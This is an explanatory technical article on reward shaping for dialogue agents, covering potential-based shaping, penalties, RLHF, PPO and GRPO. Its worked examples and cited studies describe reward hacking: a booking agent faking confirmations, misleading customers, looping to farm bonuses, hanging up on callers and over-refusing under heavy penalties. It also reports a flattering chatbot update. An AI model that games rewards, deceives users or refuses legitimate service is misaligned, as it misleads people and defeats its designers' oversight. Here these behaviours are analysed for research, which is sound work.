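# Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning for Safe Dialogue Policies

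## How a conversation is trained by reward, and what shaping adds

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Researchers have applied it to conversational systems since the late 1990s, first to narrow services such as finding a restaurant by phone, and more recently to the large language models behind general chatbots. Reward shaping means adding to that reward, or changing its form, so that the system learns faster or behaves differently. Older work used shaping mostly to speed up learning, while much of the newer work uses it for safety, for example to make a chatbot less abusive or less quick to refuse ordinary requests.

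### A conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually treats dialogue as a Markov decision process, the standard model of making one choice after another. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the version common in research on task-oriented dialogue. At each turn, the state holds what the system needs to know about the conversation so far. The system takes an action, the user's answer moves the conversation to a new state, and the system receives a reward. The policy is the rule that picks the action from the state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the conversation, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, because the return varies between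 users, some of whom are patient and others hasty.

In older systems, the action is a dialogue act, which consists of a type, such as "request" or "inform", and the details it concerns, such as a price range. One module tracks the state and another turns the chosen act into words, so the policy only selects an act from a predefined set. The user is part of the environment. Real users are slow and expensive, so most training uses a simulated user, a program that picks a random goal and keeps a list of things to tell the system and ask it. Kwan and colleagues warn that there is no settled way to measure how closely such a program resembles a person.

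A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time instead of choosing it from a menu. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action as the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a coarser view in which the whole reply is a single action and an episode is one prompt and one reply, usually without discounting. The coarser view is convenient, but it leaves out the user's answer. If a reply misleads someone and the damage appears three turns later, the reward cannot reflect it, because training on single replies never reaches that turn. Lambert notes that one can also model several turns as a longer episode.

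### The booking agent

The running example is a restaurant-booking agent based on the system in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), which searched about 150 venues in Cambridge. Users could narrow the search by three attributes, assumed here to be food, area and price. The agent loses 1 point per turn and gains 20 if it completes the booking. This is the base reward, the reward for the task before any additions or rescaling. Without discounting, the return is 20 − T for a booking that takes T turns and −T for a conversation that fails after T turns. *AgentGraph* (2019), another study of restaurant-style dialogue, defines its reward the same way. A booking in eight turns has a return of 12, and a conversation that reaches the 30-turn limit without a booking has a return of −30.

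This reward defines the goal well but gives the agent little guidance on reaching it. An agent that starts from random behaviour seldom books anything, so nearly all its early conversations are failures. A 12-turn conversation in which the agent gathers all three preferences, finds a suitable place and fails only at the last step scores −12, the same as one in which it asks for the area twelve times. Shorter failures lose fewer points, so the agent may first learn to say goodbye immediately, which would keep it from ever discovering the 20 points for a booking. When a booking does happen, the 20 points arrive on the final turn, and the algorithm needs many conversations to work out which earlier actions earned them. Discounting weakens the signal further, since at γ = 0.9, 20 points on the eighth turn count for less than 10 on the first. Su and colleagues were concerned about this because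 they wanted to train on live users, who have to sit through the bad conversations.

### Three ways to shape the reward, and one to shape the policy

Potential-based shaping gives every state a score, the potential φ, and pays the agent for the change in that score from one state to the next:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, and F an extra reward added to the base reward. For the booking agent, suppose the potential is 2 points for each preference it knows. With γ = 1, the agent gains 2 points as soon as it learns the price range and loses 2 if it loses track of it, so it gains nothing by repeatedly clearing the answer and asking again. The two failures above now receive different rewards during training, because one of them collected points along the way. The potential can come from a designer's judgement or from data. Su and colleagues trained a neural network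 on simulated conversations to predict the return, and used its turn-by-turn output as the potential.

An auxiliary reward is a bonus or penalty that can change which policy is best. Suppose the base reward is 20 for a booking and −1 for each turn. A pushy agent books 90% of the time in eight turns by pressing each user, once per conversation, to accept a place they did not ask for. Its average return is 18 − 8 = 10. A courteous agent also takes eight turns but books only 80% of the time, so it averages 8. A penalty of 3 for each pressuring reply lowers the pushy agent's average to 7, below the courteous agent's. A penalty of 1 would be too small, because the pushy agent would still average 9. Published task rewards contain similar terms. One version in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) adds 0.1 for each request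 for information and subtracts 0.5 for each repetition.

A reward transformation passes an existing reward through a function before training on it. The simplest is a cap, and another is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. These functions never score a better conversation below a worse one, but they can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose a steady booking agent always succeeds in 10 turns, for a return of 10, while an erratic one succeeds in 4 turns half the time and 14 the other half, for returns of 16 and 6 and an average of 11. If the return is capped at 10, the steady agent still averages 10, but the erratic one drops to 8. The 2022 study just mentioned also tried passing its combined reward through a sigmoid. Every version beat a system without reinforcement learning, but plain success, scored 1 or 0, worked best, so adding detail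 to a reward does not necessarily help.

Policy shaping leaves the reward alone and acts on the choice of action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced it for agents that learn small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger while a teacher, simulated in their tests, labels moves "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods had turned such labels into rewards, which forces someone to decide how many points "yes, that's right" is worth. Griffith and colleagues treat the labels as evidence about the action itself. If labels are correct with probability C, and an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

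C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7 and Δ = 3, this probability is about 0.93. It is always 0.5 when C = 0.5, because the labels are then random. The algorithm then multiplies the probabilities from the teacher's labels by those from the agent's policy and rescales the products to sum to 1.

Wang, Peng and Wong (2020), in *Learning Efficient Dialogue Policy from Demonstrations through Shaping*, applied the method to dialogue, including restaurant reservations. Dialogue has too many states for anyone to label each one, so they trained a model on human conversations to predict what a person would do next, and used samples from that model in place of labels. In the booking example, suppose the agent's own policy gives a 50% chance to asking the price, 30% to offering a restaurant and 20% to saying goodbye, while the human-based probabilities are 60%, 35% and 5%. Multiplying each pair of probabilities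 and rescaling the results to total 100% lowers the chance of a premature goodbye from 20% to about 2%.

Papers often use "reward shaping" for all of this. Yang and colleagues list bonuses for length, format and style under that name, and describe shaping as guidance that does not "substantially" alter the best policy. A length bonus, unlike a potential, cannot guarantee that. Lambert applies "shaped reward" to a preference score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The term has also covered human advice about actions whenever engineers converted it into points.

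The safety guarantees a designer can make depend on the kind of shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the pushy agent is optimal under the base reward, no potential will make the courteous one optimal. An auxiliary penalty can, but it doesn't guarantee that the new best policy will still book tables well. Whether a transformation changes the best policy depends on the function and on how returns vary. Policy shaping can keep an agent away from bad actions while the guidance is in force, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal under the underlying reward.

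### Learning from preferences, PPO and GRPO

Open-ended chat has no equivalent of a completed booking. The usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the probability of reply A beating reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ the sigmoid. A lead of 1 point means that A should win about 73% of the time; a lead of 2, about 88%. Only differences count, since adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, and so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The language model then trains to maximise

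r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply and π the policy. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's word probabilities away from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. A larger β keeps the two closer together. The penalty is there because a reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that drifts far enough can find text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and that many such projects switch them off entirely.

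Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, became the best-known algorithm for this step after OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which the language model is the policy and a second learned component, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the reply. The gap between the actual result and the estimate is the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO also limits how far each round of updates can push a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token that had a 10% probability when the model wrote the reply gets no further push once it passes 12%.

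*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic and so needs much less memory. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four replies with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage. Because of this normalization, doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, but capping the rewards or passing them through a sigmoid can change them. If none of the replies to a prompt incurs a toxicity penalty, the penalty doesn't affect what the model learns from that prompt.

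### How researchers measure the outcome

Task success is the share of conversations that achieve the user's goal. Two agents can have the same average reward but different task success. For example, an agent that books 80% of the time in six turns and one that books 90% of the time in eight both average 10 points. Researchers can check success objectively, against a goal they assigned, or ask the user, and the two results do not always agree. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), a study with recruited users, the baseline system learned only from conversations in which the user's verdict matched the objective check.

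Measures of harm usually depend on a judge, which is a classifier or language model that labels replies. Toxicity is the degree to which a reply is insulting, hateful or threatening, and studies report either an average score or the share of replies above a threshold. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful reply. These requests may be blunt or disguised as a story or role-play. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, as when the booking agent turns away someone who wants "a killer curry". The last two measures should be read together, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request.

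Deception is harder to score. Broadly, it means leading the user to believe something false when the system has information showing that it is false. If the booking agent says only one table is left while its database lists five, a judge that reads only the transcript will miss the lie. Researchers therefore need access to the facts behind the conversation, or a test scenario in which they control those facts.

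"Safe" also has more than one meaning in this literature. In everyday use, and in most work on chatbots, a safe policy does not harm people. In part of reinforcement learning theory, a safe update leaves the new policy no worse than the previous one, as measured by the reward. Every update to the pushy booking agent could be safe in this second sense without making the agent any less harmful. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the word more narrowly still, calling a shaping term safe if it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

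### Reward hacking

All these training methods optimise a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking is raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the designers' aim, or that work against it. Suppose the booking agent's 20 points depend on a judge that checks the transcript for a confirmed booking. A user asks for an Italian restaurant for four at seven o'clock, and the agent answers, "Your table is booked, see you at seven," without contacting the restaurant. The judge finds a confirmation, so the agent earns 19 points for a one-turn conversation in which it booked nothing, compared with 12 for a real booking that takes eight turns.

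Reward hacking also affects commercial chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had started to flatter its users. Yang and colleagues argue that shaping is tied to reward hacking because each added term gives the policy something new to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack. The false confirmation can occur without shaping if the check on the base reward is weak. But a designer who adds a bonus for polite wording to correct the pushy agent creates a second score, which the agent can inflate by apologising at every turn.

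## Theory: what an added reward can and cannot change

An agent can exploit an added reward only if its behaviour can change the reward's total over a whole conversation. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because its total is the same whatever the agent does. A penalty's total depends on the agent's behaviour, and whether the penalty makes an honest policy the best one depends on the accuracy of the judge that assigns it and the weight the designer chooses.

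### The invariance theorem

The invariance result of Ng and colleagues, that adding F = γφ(s′) − φ(s) leaves the optimal policies as they were, holds for any function φ of the state, including a badly chosen one. The shortest proof adds up the extra rewards over a conversation that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the sum is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γφ(s_T) − φ(s_T₋₁)]

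The first bracket adds γφ(s₁) and the next one subtracts it. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, so the sum telescopes to

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the conversation, only −φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot influence s₀, because it is the state in which the conversation starts. Shaping therefore changes the average return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Grześ (2017) gives this proof for tasks that end after a limited number of steps in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

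Ng and colleagues' own proof goes state by state. Let Q(s, a) be the best average return still available after the agent takes action a in state s. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by φ(s) for every action a, so the best action in each state remains the best. A similar identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the strongest form of the result, that the shaped task has the same ordering of policies as the original.

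The proof also suggests a good choice for the potential φ(s), the best average return available from s. The best action in each state then has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent could choose well by looking only one turn ahead. Designers don't know this function in advance, but they can try to approximate it. Learned potentials such as that of Su and colleagues rest on a similar idea.

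### The agent that keeps confirming

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the designer knows something about the environment. This is easiest to see with γ = 1, where a bonus that is not a difference in potential can add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. In an environment where the route with the smaller total is slightly better for the task, the bonus makes the agent prefer the worse route.

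The booking agent shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a designer wants it to check what it has heard, and adds 2 points each time it confirms a slot (the food, the area or the price). Each turn subtracts 1 point, so the agent gains a net 1 point every time it confirms the price range again. A normal booking takes eight turns, three of them confirmations, and now returns 20 − 8 + 6 = 18. If the agent stretches the same conversation to the 30-turn limit with 22 more confirmations and books the table on the last turn, it gets 20 − 30 + 50 = 40. Without a turn limit, it would get even more by repeating confirmations forever and never booking the table.

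If a potential of 2 points for each confirmed slot replaces the bonus, the agent earns no shaping reward for confirming the price again, because the number of confirmed slots stays the same. It just loses a point for the turn. At the end the potential falls from 6 to 0, which cancels the points gained along the way. The eight-turn booking returns 12 and the 30-turn version returns −10, the same as under the base reward.

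This kind of loop has happened in practice. In Ng and colleagues' standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 with a reward for driving towards a goal and no penalty for driving away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles near its starting point. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a similar bonus in small grid worlds, where an agent that sees only nearby cells must find a goal. None of the 20 runs with the bonus learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever was worth about as much as reaching the goal.

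A bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged. In the earlier example of the pushy agent, the 1-point penalty did so because it was too small to matter, but the designer could know that only by knowing the return of each policy. This matters more now that language models write reward functions, as in Text2Reward and Eureka. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that these functions are not potential-based and can change the optimal policy if the language model has misdescribed the task.

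### The end of the conversation

The telescoping sum leaves γᵀφ(s_T), which the agent can influence because it depends on where the conversation ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent keeps the potential it ends with, it prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at the last state of every conversation fixes this. Dropping the shaping reward on the last turn isn't enough, because the same imbalance can then arise one turn earlier.

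In the booking example, suppose a customer does not care about the price. If the agent asks anyway, it loses 1 point for the turn and gains 2 from the rise in potential. If the potential returns to zero at the end, the agent loses those 2 points and has nothing to gain from asking. If it does not, the agent comes out 1 point ahead and will ask every such customer this pointless question. A one-time bonus of 2 for each confirmed slot produces the same behaviour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that one-time milestone bonuses stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action it prefers.

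When training code cuts off a conversation at a time limit, such as turn 30, the potential at that turn also has to be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not set the potential to zero at the time limit in their experiments, but with γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, discounting shrank the leftover term to about 4% of its size. Dialogue systems cannot count on this because conversations are short, and Yang and colleagues note that training for language models commonly uses γ = 1, which means the leftover term does not shrink at all. A neural network is also unlikely to output exactly zero on the last turn, so the code has to set a learned potential to zero explicitly.

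### When the system cannot see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the state, but a booking agent does not know what the caller wants. It may have heard either "Thai" or "tapas". Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the usual approach is to let the agent act on a belief, which is a probability for each thing the user might want. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, define the potential on the belief:

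F = γφ(b′) − φ(b)

where b is the belief before the turn and b′ the belief after it. The potential can be an average over the possible states. If a correctly understood food preference is worth 2 points and the agent is 70% sure of "Thai", that average is 1.4. It can also measure how certain the agent is, so that a question which settles the matter raises it. The sum telescopes as before, since each conversation produces a sequence of beliefs just as it produces a sequence of states.

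Eck and colleagues only sketched the proof in 2013, and Su and colleagues credit the full proof to a longer 2015 paper. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for a chatbot's belief about what type of person it is talking to, and builds a training reward on it.

The potential does not always have to be based on the agent's belief. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated their potentials from the whole map, although the agent saw only a small part of it. The added rewards still cancel because they cancel along every possible path. By the same reasoning, a designer who trains with simulated users could base the potential on the simulated user's actual goal, but with real callers only the belief is available.

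### Why no potential makes the agent honest

Suppose the booking agent can raise its success rate by misleading customers, for instance by falsely claiming that only one table is left. Under the base reward, its average return is 12 if it is honest and 16 if it misleads. Potential-based shaping subtracts φ(s₀) from both averages, so misleading is still the better policy by 4 points.

The result is the same even if the potential measures honesty. Suppose the designer uses a score that drops by 10 as soon as the agent makes a false claim. The agent loses 10 points on that turn but gets them back at the end of the conversation, when the potential has to return to zero. If the designer skips the reset, the agent loses the 10 points for good (with γ = 1), but the score is then an auxiliary reward, and the invariance theorem no longer applies.

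So the guarantee applies to whatever behaviour the base reward favours, including behaviour the designer would find unacceptable. Making honesty optimal requires a different objective. A designer can combine the two methods, using a potential to speed up learning and a penalty to change what the agent learns, but the safety of the result depends entirely on the penalty.

### How heavy the penalty should be

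Let a judge read each conversation and charge the agent λ points if it flags the conversation as misleading. The judge makes mistakes. It flags a misleading conversation with probability d, the detection rate, and an honest one with probability f, the false-alarm rate. The agent can also decline to serve the customer, which is worth about 0 and which, for simplicity, the judge never flags. The average returns are then

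- honest: 12 − λf
- misleading: 16 − λd
- declining: 0

Honesty beats misleading if λ(d − f) is greater than 4, and it beats declining if λf is less than 12. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, both conditions hold when λ is between 10 and 120. Below 10 the agent misleads customers, and above 120 it turns them away because the expected penalty for honest service is too high.

| Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Values of λ that make honesty the best policy |
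|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | about 4.5 to 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 to 120 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 to 120 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | none |

The range closes when d/f falls to 16/12, the ratio of the misleading return to the honest one, so the judge has to be more than a third more likely to flag a misleading conversation than an honest one. With the judge in the last row, honesty is never the best policy, and the agent switches directly from misleading to declining when the penalty λ reaches 64.

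Customers differ from these averages. On a busy Saturday, an honest agent may find a table for very few customers, so honesty is worth only 2 points while misleading is still worth 16. The ratio of these values is 8, but the judge with d = 0.5 and f = 0.1 has a ratio of only 5, so no penalty makes honesty the best policy for these customers. At λ = 50, the agent serves its ordinary customers honestly and declines to serve the Saturday customers. This over-refusal occurs even though λ is well inside the range for the average customer.

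The detection rate can also fall during training, because the agent may find misleading phrases that the judge does not detect. At λ = 20, a drop in d from 0.5 to 0.25 makes misleading score higher than honesty again, by 11 points to 10. At λ = 100, misleading would still score well below honesty after that drop, but honesty would be only 2 points ahead of declining. If the false-alarm rate then turned out to be 13% instead of 10%, the agent would stop serving people. Constrained training, in which the designer sets a limit on flagged conversations and the algorithm adjusts λ to meet it, removes the need to guess the weight, but the result still depends on the judge's errors.

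### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A more ambitious aim would be a proxy reward that is safe to optimise however far training goes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward.

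Their simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but small changes in what is left out can make it harmful.

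The main theorem is that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant. A constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so we can picture each policy as a point and each reward as the direction in which return increases. If two rewards point in different directions, there is always a small step that raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and an agent that can adjust all its probabilities freely can take that step.

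Suppose the true value of the booking agent's policy, counting the harm to customers, is 12 for honesty, 0 for declining and −10 for misleading. With λ = 20, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the proxy, which is the penalised reward, gives them values of 10, 0 and 6. Both rewards rank honesty first, but the pair is hackable because the proxy ranks misleading above declining. Raising λ to 50 changes the proxy values to 7, 0 and −9, and the two rankings now agree. But the pair becomes hackable again if the agent can also toss a coin at the start of each conversation to decide whether to be honest or misleading. That policy has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of −1, so the true reward ranks it above declining and the proxy ranks it below.

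Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction. Their second theorem is that any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem also requires that the policies not all lie on a single line in the geometric picture, as honesty, misleading and the coin-toss policy do. The correction is minor and does not affect the main theorem.

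With potential-based shaping, the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the base reward, so it is an unhackable proxy for the base reward. If the base reward is a poor proxy for what the designers want, the shaped reward is an equally poor one.

### How much of this training can reach

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since no training run visits every policy. Their definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to come across them. It also counts the proxy's failure to reward excellent behaviour, even behaviour the agent will not discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that designers have to limit the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or find methods that do not rely on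 maximising a reward.

A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is less strict. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and it is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference. By this standard, the proxy with the penalty of 50 is not hackable, because its best policy is honest. The definition suits language models well, because the model before reinforcement learning is a natural reference. But it depends on the best policy under the proxy, which training may not reach.

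For language models, the KL penalty limits how far training can go. With a reward r and a penalty of weight β, the best policy has an exact form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Suppose the reference model misleads the user in 1% of its replies, and a faulty reward model scores these replies 2 points above the honest ones. With β = 1, the best policy misleads in about 7% of its replies. With β = 0.5 the share is about 36%, and with β = 0.25 it is 97%. If the reference model misled only once in a million replies, the share at β = 0.25 would be 0.3%. This supports the reply to Skalse and colleagues only when the behaviour is very rare in the reference model and the penalty is not too weak.

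*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the general version, that the true reward lost by training on a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. It also shows that averaging several reward models brings the result closer to that of the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. If every model has learned to reward confident answers, a confidently misleading booking agent will score well on all of them.

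### Before training is finished

None of the results about optimal policies describe behavior during learning, which matters for a system that learns from live users. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied this behavior on grids where stepping into a strip of lava ends the episode. They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest walkable path. The shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with no shaping. The straight-line potential did not detectably speed up learning, and agents trained with it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. Both potentials leave the ranking of policies practically unchanged.

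The rule that the potential must be 0 at every ending may explain the extra deaths. The potential rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but a step into the lava also raised it to 0. Halfway along the route, such a step earned about 0.5 points from shaping, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. This advantage cancels out over a whole episode, but an agent that is still acting almost at random has not learned that yet.

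A booking agent could have the same problem. Suppose the potential is the predicted return, and it has fallen to −8 because a conversation is going badly. Ending the conversation raises the potential to 0 and immediately gives the agent a reward of 8. The penalties it received as the potential fell offset this reward, but until the agent connects the two, it may learn to hang up on difficult callers. Adding a constant to the potential would remove the reward for hanging up without changing the best policy, but it would also reduce the reward for the final step of a successful booking. The lava result comes from a toy navigation task, and how often dialogue agents have this problem is an open question.

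Potential-based shaping can also have no effect. In GRPO, it changes the total reward of every reply in a group by the same amount, −φ(s₀), which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. A potential can therefore help only an algorithm that uses the reward of each turn or token separately. In PPO, it helps by giving the critic a better starting point. If the critic had already learned to subtract φ from its estimates, the advantages would be the same as without shaping.

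Designers often improve a learned potential while the agent is training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that the invariance result still holds for potentials that change over time. The result does not establish how fast they can change before learning becomes unstable, which Bahrpeyma (2026) lists as an open question in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

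Training that falls short of the optimum can also work against safety. In experiments on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained clearly less reward than is theoretically possible for the same KL distance. Such a shortfall may limit the harm from a bad proxy, but it can also keep a policy from reaching the honest optimum under a good one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of simple test environments with hidden safety goals, found that capable models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered the safe policy. In the booking example, an agent that starts out good at persuasion might never try enough honest conversations to learn that they earn more reward under the penalty.

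## Trials with simulated and recruited users: learning speed, task success and toxicity

Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn that policy faster. Researchers began to test whether it does in dialogue around 2013, mostly with simulated users and systems that chose from a small set of dialogue acts. Language models have since replaced those systems, so the old success rates are mainly of historical interest. Whether shaping helps is still an open question, because people who train language-model agents also have to decide whether to reward single turns or only the finished task.

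### Splitting one score across many turns

Users can usually rate a conversation as a whole, but they seldom know which turn decided it. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, tried to work this out from data. Their restaurant information system had three slots to fill: location, price range and type of food. They ran 600 simulated conversations in which the system chose its actions at random, and scored each one with a formula:

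score = −3 × empty slots + 0.25 × correct slots − 0.75 × wrong slots − 0.015 × turns

The formula stood in for the ratings that real users would give on a questionnaire.

They used these scores to estimate the value V of each state, which is roughly the average score of the conversations that passed through it. The agent's only rewards were γV(s′) − V(s) for each turn and V(s₀) at the start. Over a conversation of T turns, these add up to γᵀV(s_T), an estimate of the score based on the state in which the conversation ended. With an ordinary potential, the designer has to set this leftover term to zero. Here it is all the agent optimises, so the agent is trained on an estimate of the score rather than the score itself. The estimate was fairly good, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores. A second method fitted a reward to each type of transition, so that the rewards in a conversation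 added up to its score as closely as possible, and reached 0.84.

El Asri and colleagues trained one policy with each of the two rewards, and a third that received the score only at the end. Over 200 new simulated conversations each, the policy trained on state values averaged 0.13, the one trained on transitions 0.06, and the one with the end score 0.01. The 95% confidence intervals, about ±0.1, overlap. The policy trained on state values confirmed all three slots and took 11.6 turns, while the one with the end score confirmed fewer than one on average and took 8.6. The formula implies that the extra turns reduced wrong slots from about 0.6 to about 0.45 per conversation.

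Current systems often get their detailed scores from a language model that applies a checklist of criteria. *CM2* (2026) trains an agent on such checklist rewards, for tasks where no program can verify the result. The trained agent scored 8 points higher on a customer-service benchmark than the same model after supervised training alone. This gain includes everything that reinforcement learning added, so the checklist's own contribution could be smaller.

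### Rewards from the user's reactions

People also react during a conversation, for example by smiling or frowning. Ferreira and Lefèvre proposed turning such reactions into a potential in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning* (2013). They had no camera, so they computed the signals from the internal state of a simulated user. The potential fell when the simulated user had to correct the system or repeat itself, and rose when the system filled a slot. It had five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They chose the weights by hand.

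The base reward was the usual −1 per turn and +20 for success. Over 50 training runs, the agent with the added signals needed about 100 conversations to reach the average return that the standard agent reached after 200. Negative signals alone helped a little, positive signals alone made learning slightly worse, and random signals harmed it most. Apart from the effect of random signals, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

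Ferreira and Lefèvre then tested harder conditions, in which the system misunderstood 20% of what the user told it and 10% of the verdicts on whether a conversation had succeeded were wrong. After 400 training conversations, the standard agent succeeded in 91.1% of its tests and the agent with accurate signals in 93.4%. Reversing 30% of the signals removed most of this benefit, lowering success to 91.7%. With half of them reversed, the signals held no information and success averaged 89.3%. A random potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still slow learning.

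These signals were better than any a camera could provide, because they came from the simulated user's own list of what it still had to do. Ferreira and Lefèvre (2015), in *Reinforcement-learning based dialogue system for human–robot interactions with socially-inspired rewards*, then tested the method with people talking to a robot and reported that these trials also supported it. They suggested a simpler source of signals too, which is explicit approval or disapproval from the designer, who talks to the system early in training. Recent work again uses the user's reactions, but a language model now plays the user and labels its own reactions.

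### A recurrent network as the potential

A hand-made potential like Ferreira and Lefèvre's depends on knowing what the user wants, which a live system does not. Su and colleagues wanted one that needed only the conversation. They used a recurrent neural network, a kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. At each turn it read the system's beliefs about the user's goal, the latest user and system actions and the turn number, and it produced one number, r_t. They trained it on simulated conversations to minimise

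(R − Σ r_t)²

where R is the return of the whole conversation. The turn outputs therefore had to add up to the return, which pushed the network to spread the credit over the turns. Three versions of the network performed about equally well. One of them predicted returns almost as well after 1,000 training conversations as after 18,000, so a team without a simulator could collect and label enough real ones.

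The outputs then served as the potential, which is unusual because Su and colleagues had trained them to behave like rewards, while a potential normally estimates the return still to come. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any potential that ends at zero. For example, if the network outputs 2, 3, 5, 3 and 2 over a five-turn booking with a return of 15, then with γ = 1 the agent receives extra rewards of 2, 1, 2, −2 and −3, which sum to zero. The last reward is −3 because the potential drops from 3 to zero on the final turn.

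If the network overrates confirmations and the designer adds its outputs directly to the base reward, the agent can gain more by confirming repeatedly than by booking, as it did with the confirmation bonus. If the designer uses the outputs as a potential instead, the same mistake can waste training time, but it can't make a failed conversation more rewarding than a booking.

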